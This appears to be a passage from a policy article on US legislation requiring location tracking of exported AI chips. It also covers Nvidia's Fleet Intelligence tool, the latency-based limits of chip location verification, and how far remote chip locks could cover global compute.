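No American law requires a lock in AI chips, but Congress may soon require a way to check where exported chips are. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three bills on chip exports to the annual defence bill. According to Faisal, Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, and Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Congress had not yet held the final vote.

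One of the three bills, the Chip Security Act, would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. The other two would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict exports of chipmaking machines. China had already denounced the plan in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). It would probably object even more to a lock that the US government controlled.

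*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), by a blogger who admits to having no legal training, quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. Under that version, the Commerce Department could choose between technical checks and "periodic" audits, and exporters would have to report failed checks and signs of tampering. An owner could prepare for a periodic audit by moving chips elsewhere, and Rehman would prefer surprise visits, as in nuclear inspections.

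In March 2026, Nvidia's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account.

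Foster wants to go further. He originally told Reuters that he was planning a bill to keep chips from starting up without a proper export licence. He now intends to propose in 2027 that advanced chips need a licence to operate, which someone would verify before a chip could connect. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that his party will control both chambers by then. Such a requirement would be much closer to a remote lock, but the American government would control it and could refuse individual chips.

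Nvidia has meanwhile started tracking some chips itself. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool for customers to monitor their own chips. On 30 November 2026 it said that neoclouds (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use the tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It gave no start date. The tool apparently remains optional for other customers. It covers more than 100,000 chips, a small part of the millions that Nvidia has sold.

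The tool uses server data and signal travel times, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a nearby server within two milliseconds can be at most 200 kilometres away. An owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026) mentions that researchers have demonstrated such checks on Nvidia's H100.

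The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, estimates that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best (Voltgrid News, *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs*, 2026). That is enough to tell Singapore from Shanghai and give inspectors a place to start looking, but not enough to tell Singapore from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city across the strait.

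Even a lock modelled on the Chip Security Act would fall well short of Buterin's aim, because the act covers only exports. If half of the world's AI computing power were in the United States, locking the other half could cut the total by 50% at most. The act would also be slow to work, since Rehman estimates that stronger security mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after it passes. If a worldwide rule on locks took as long to take effect and computing power doubled every year, locks would not cover 90% of that power until 2034.
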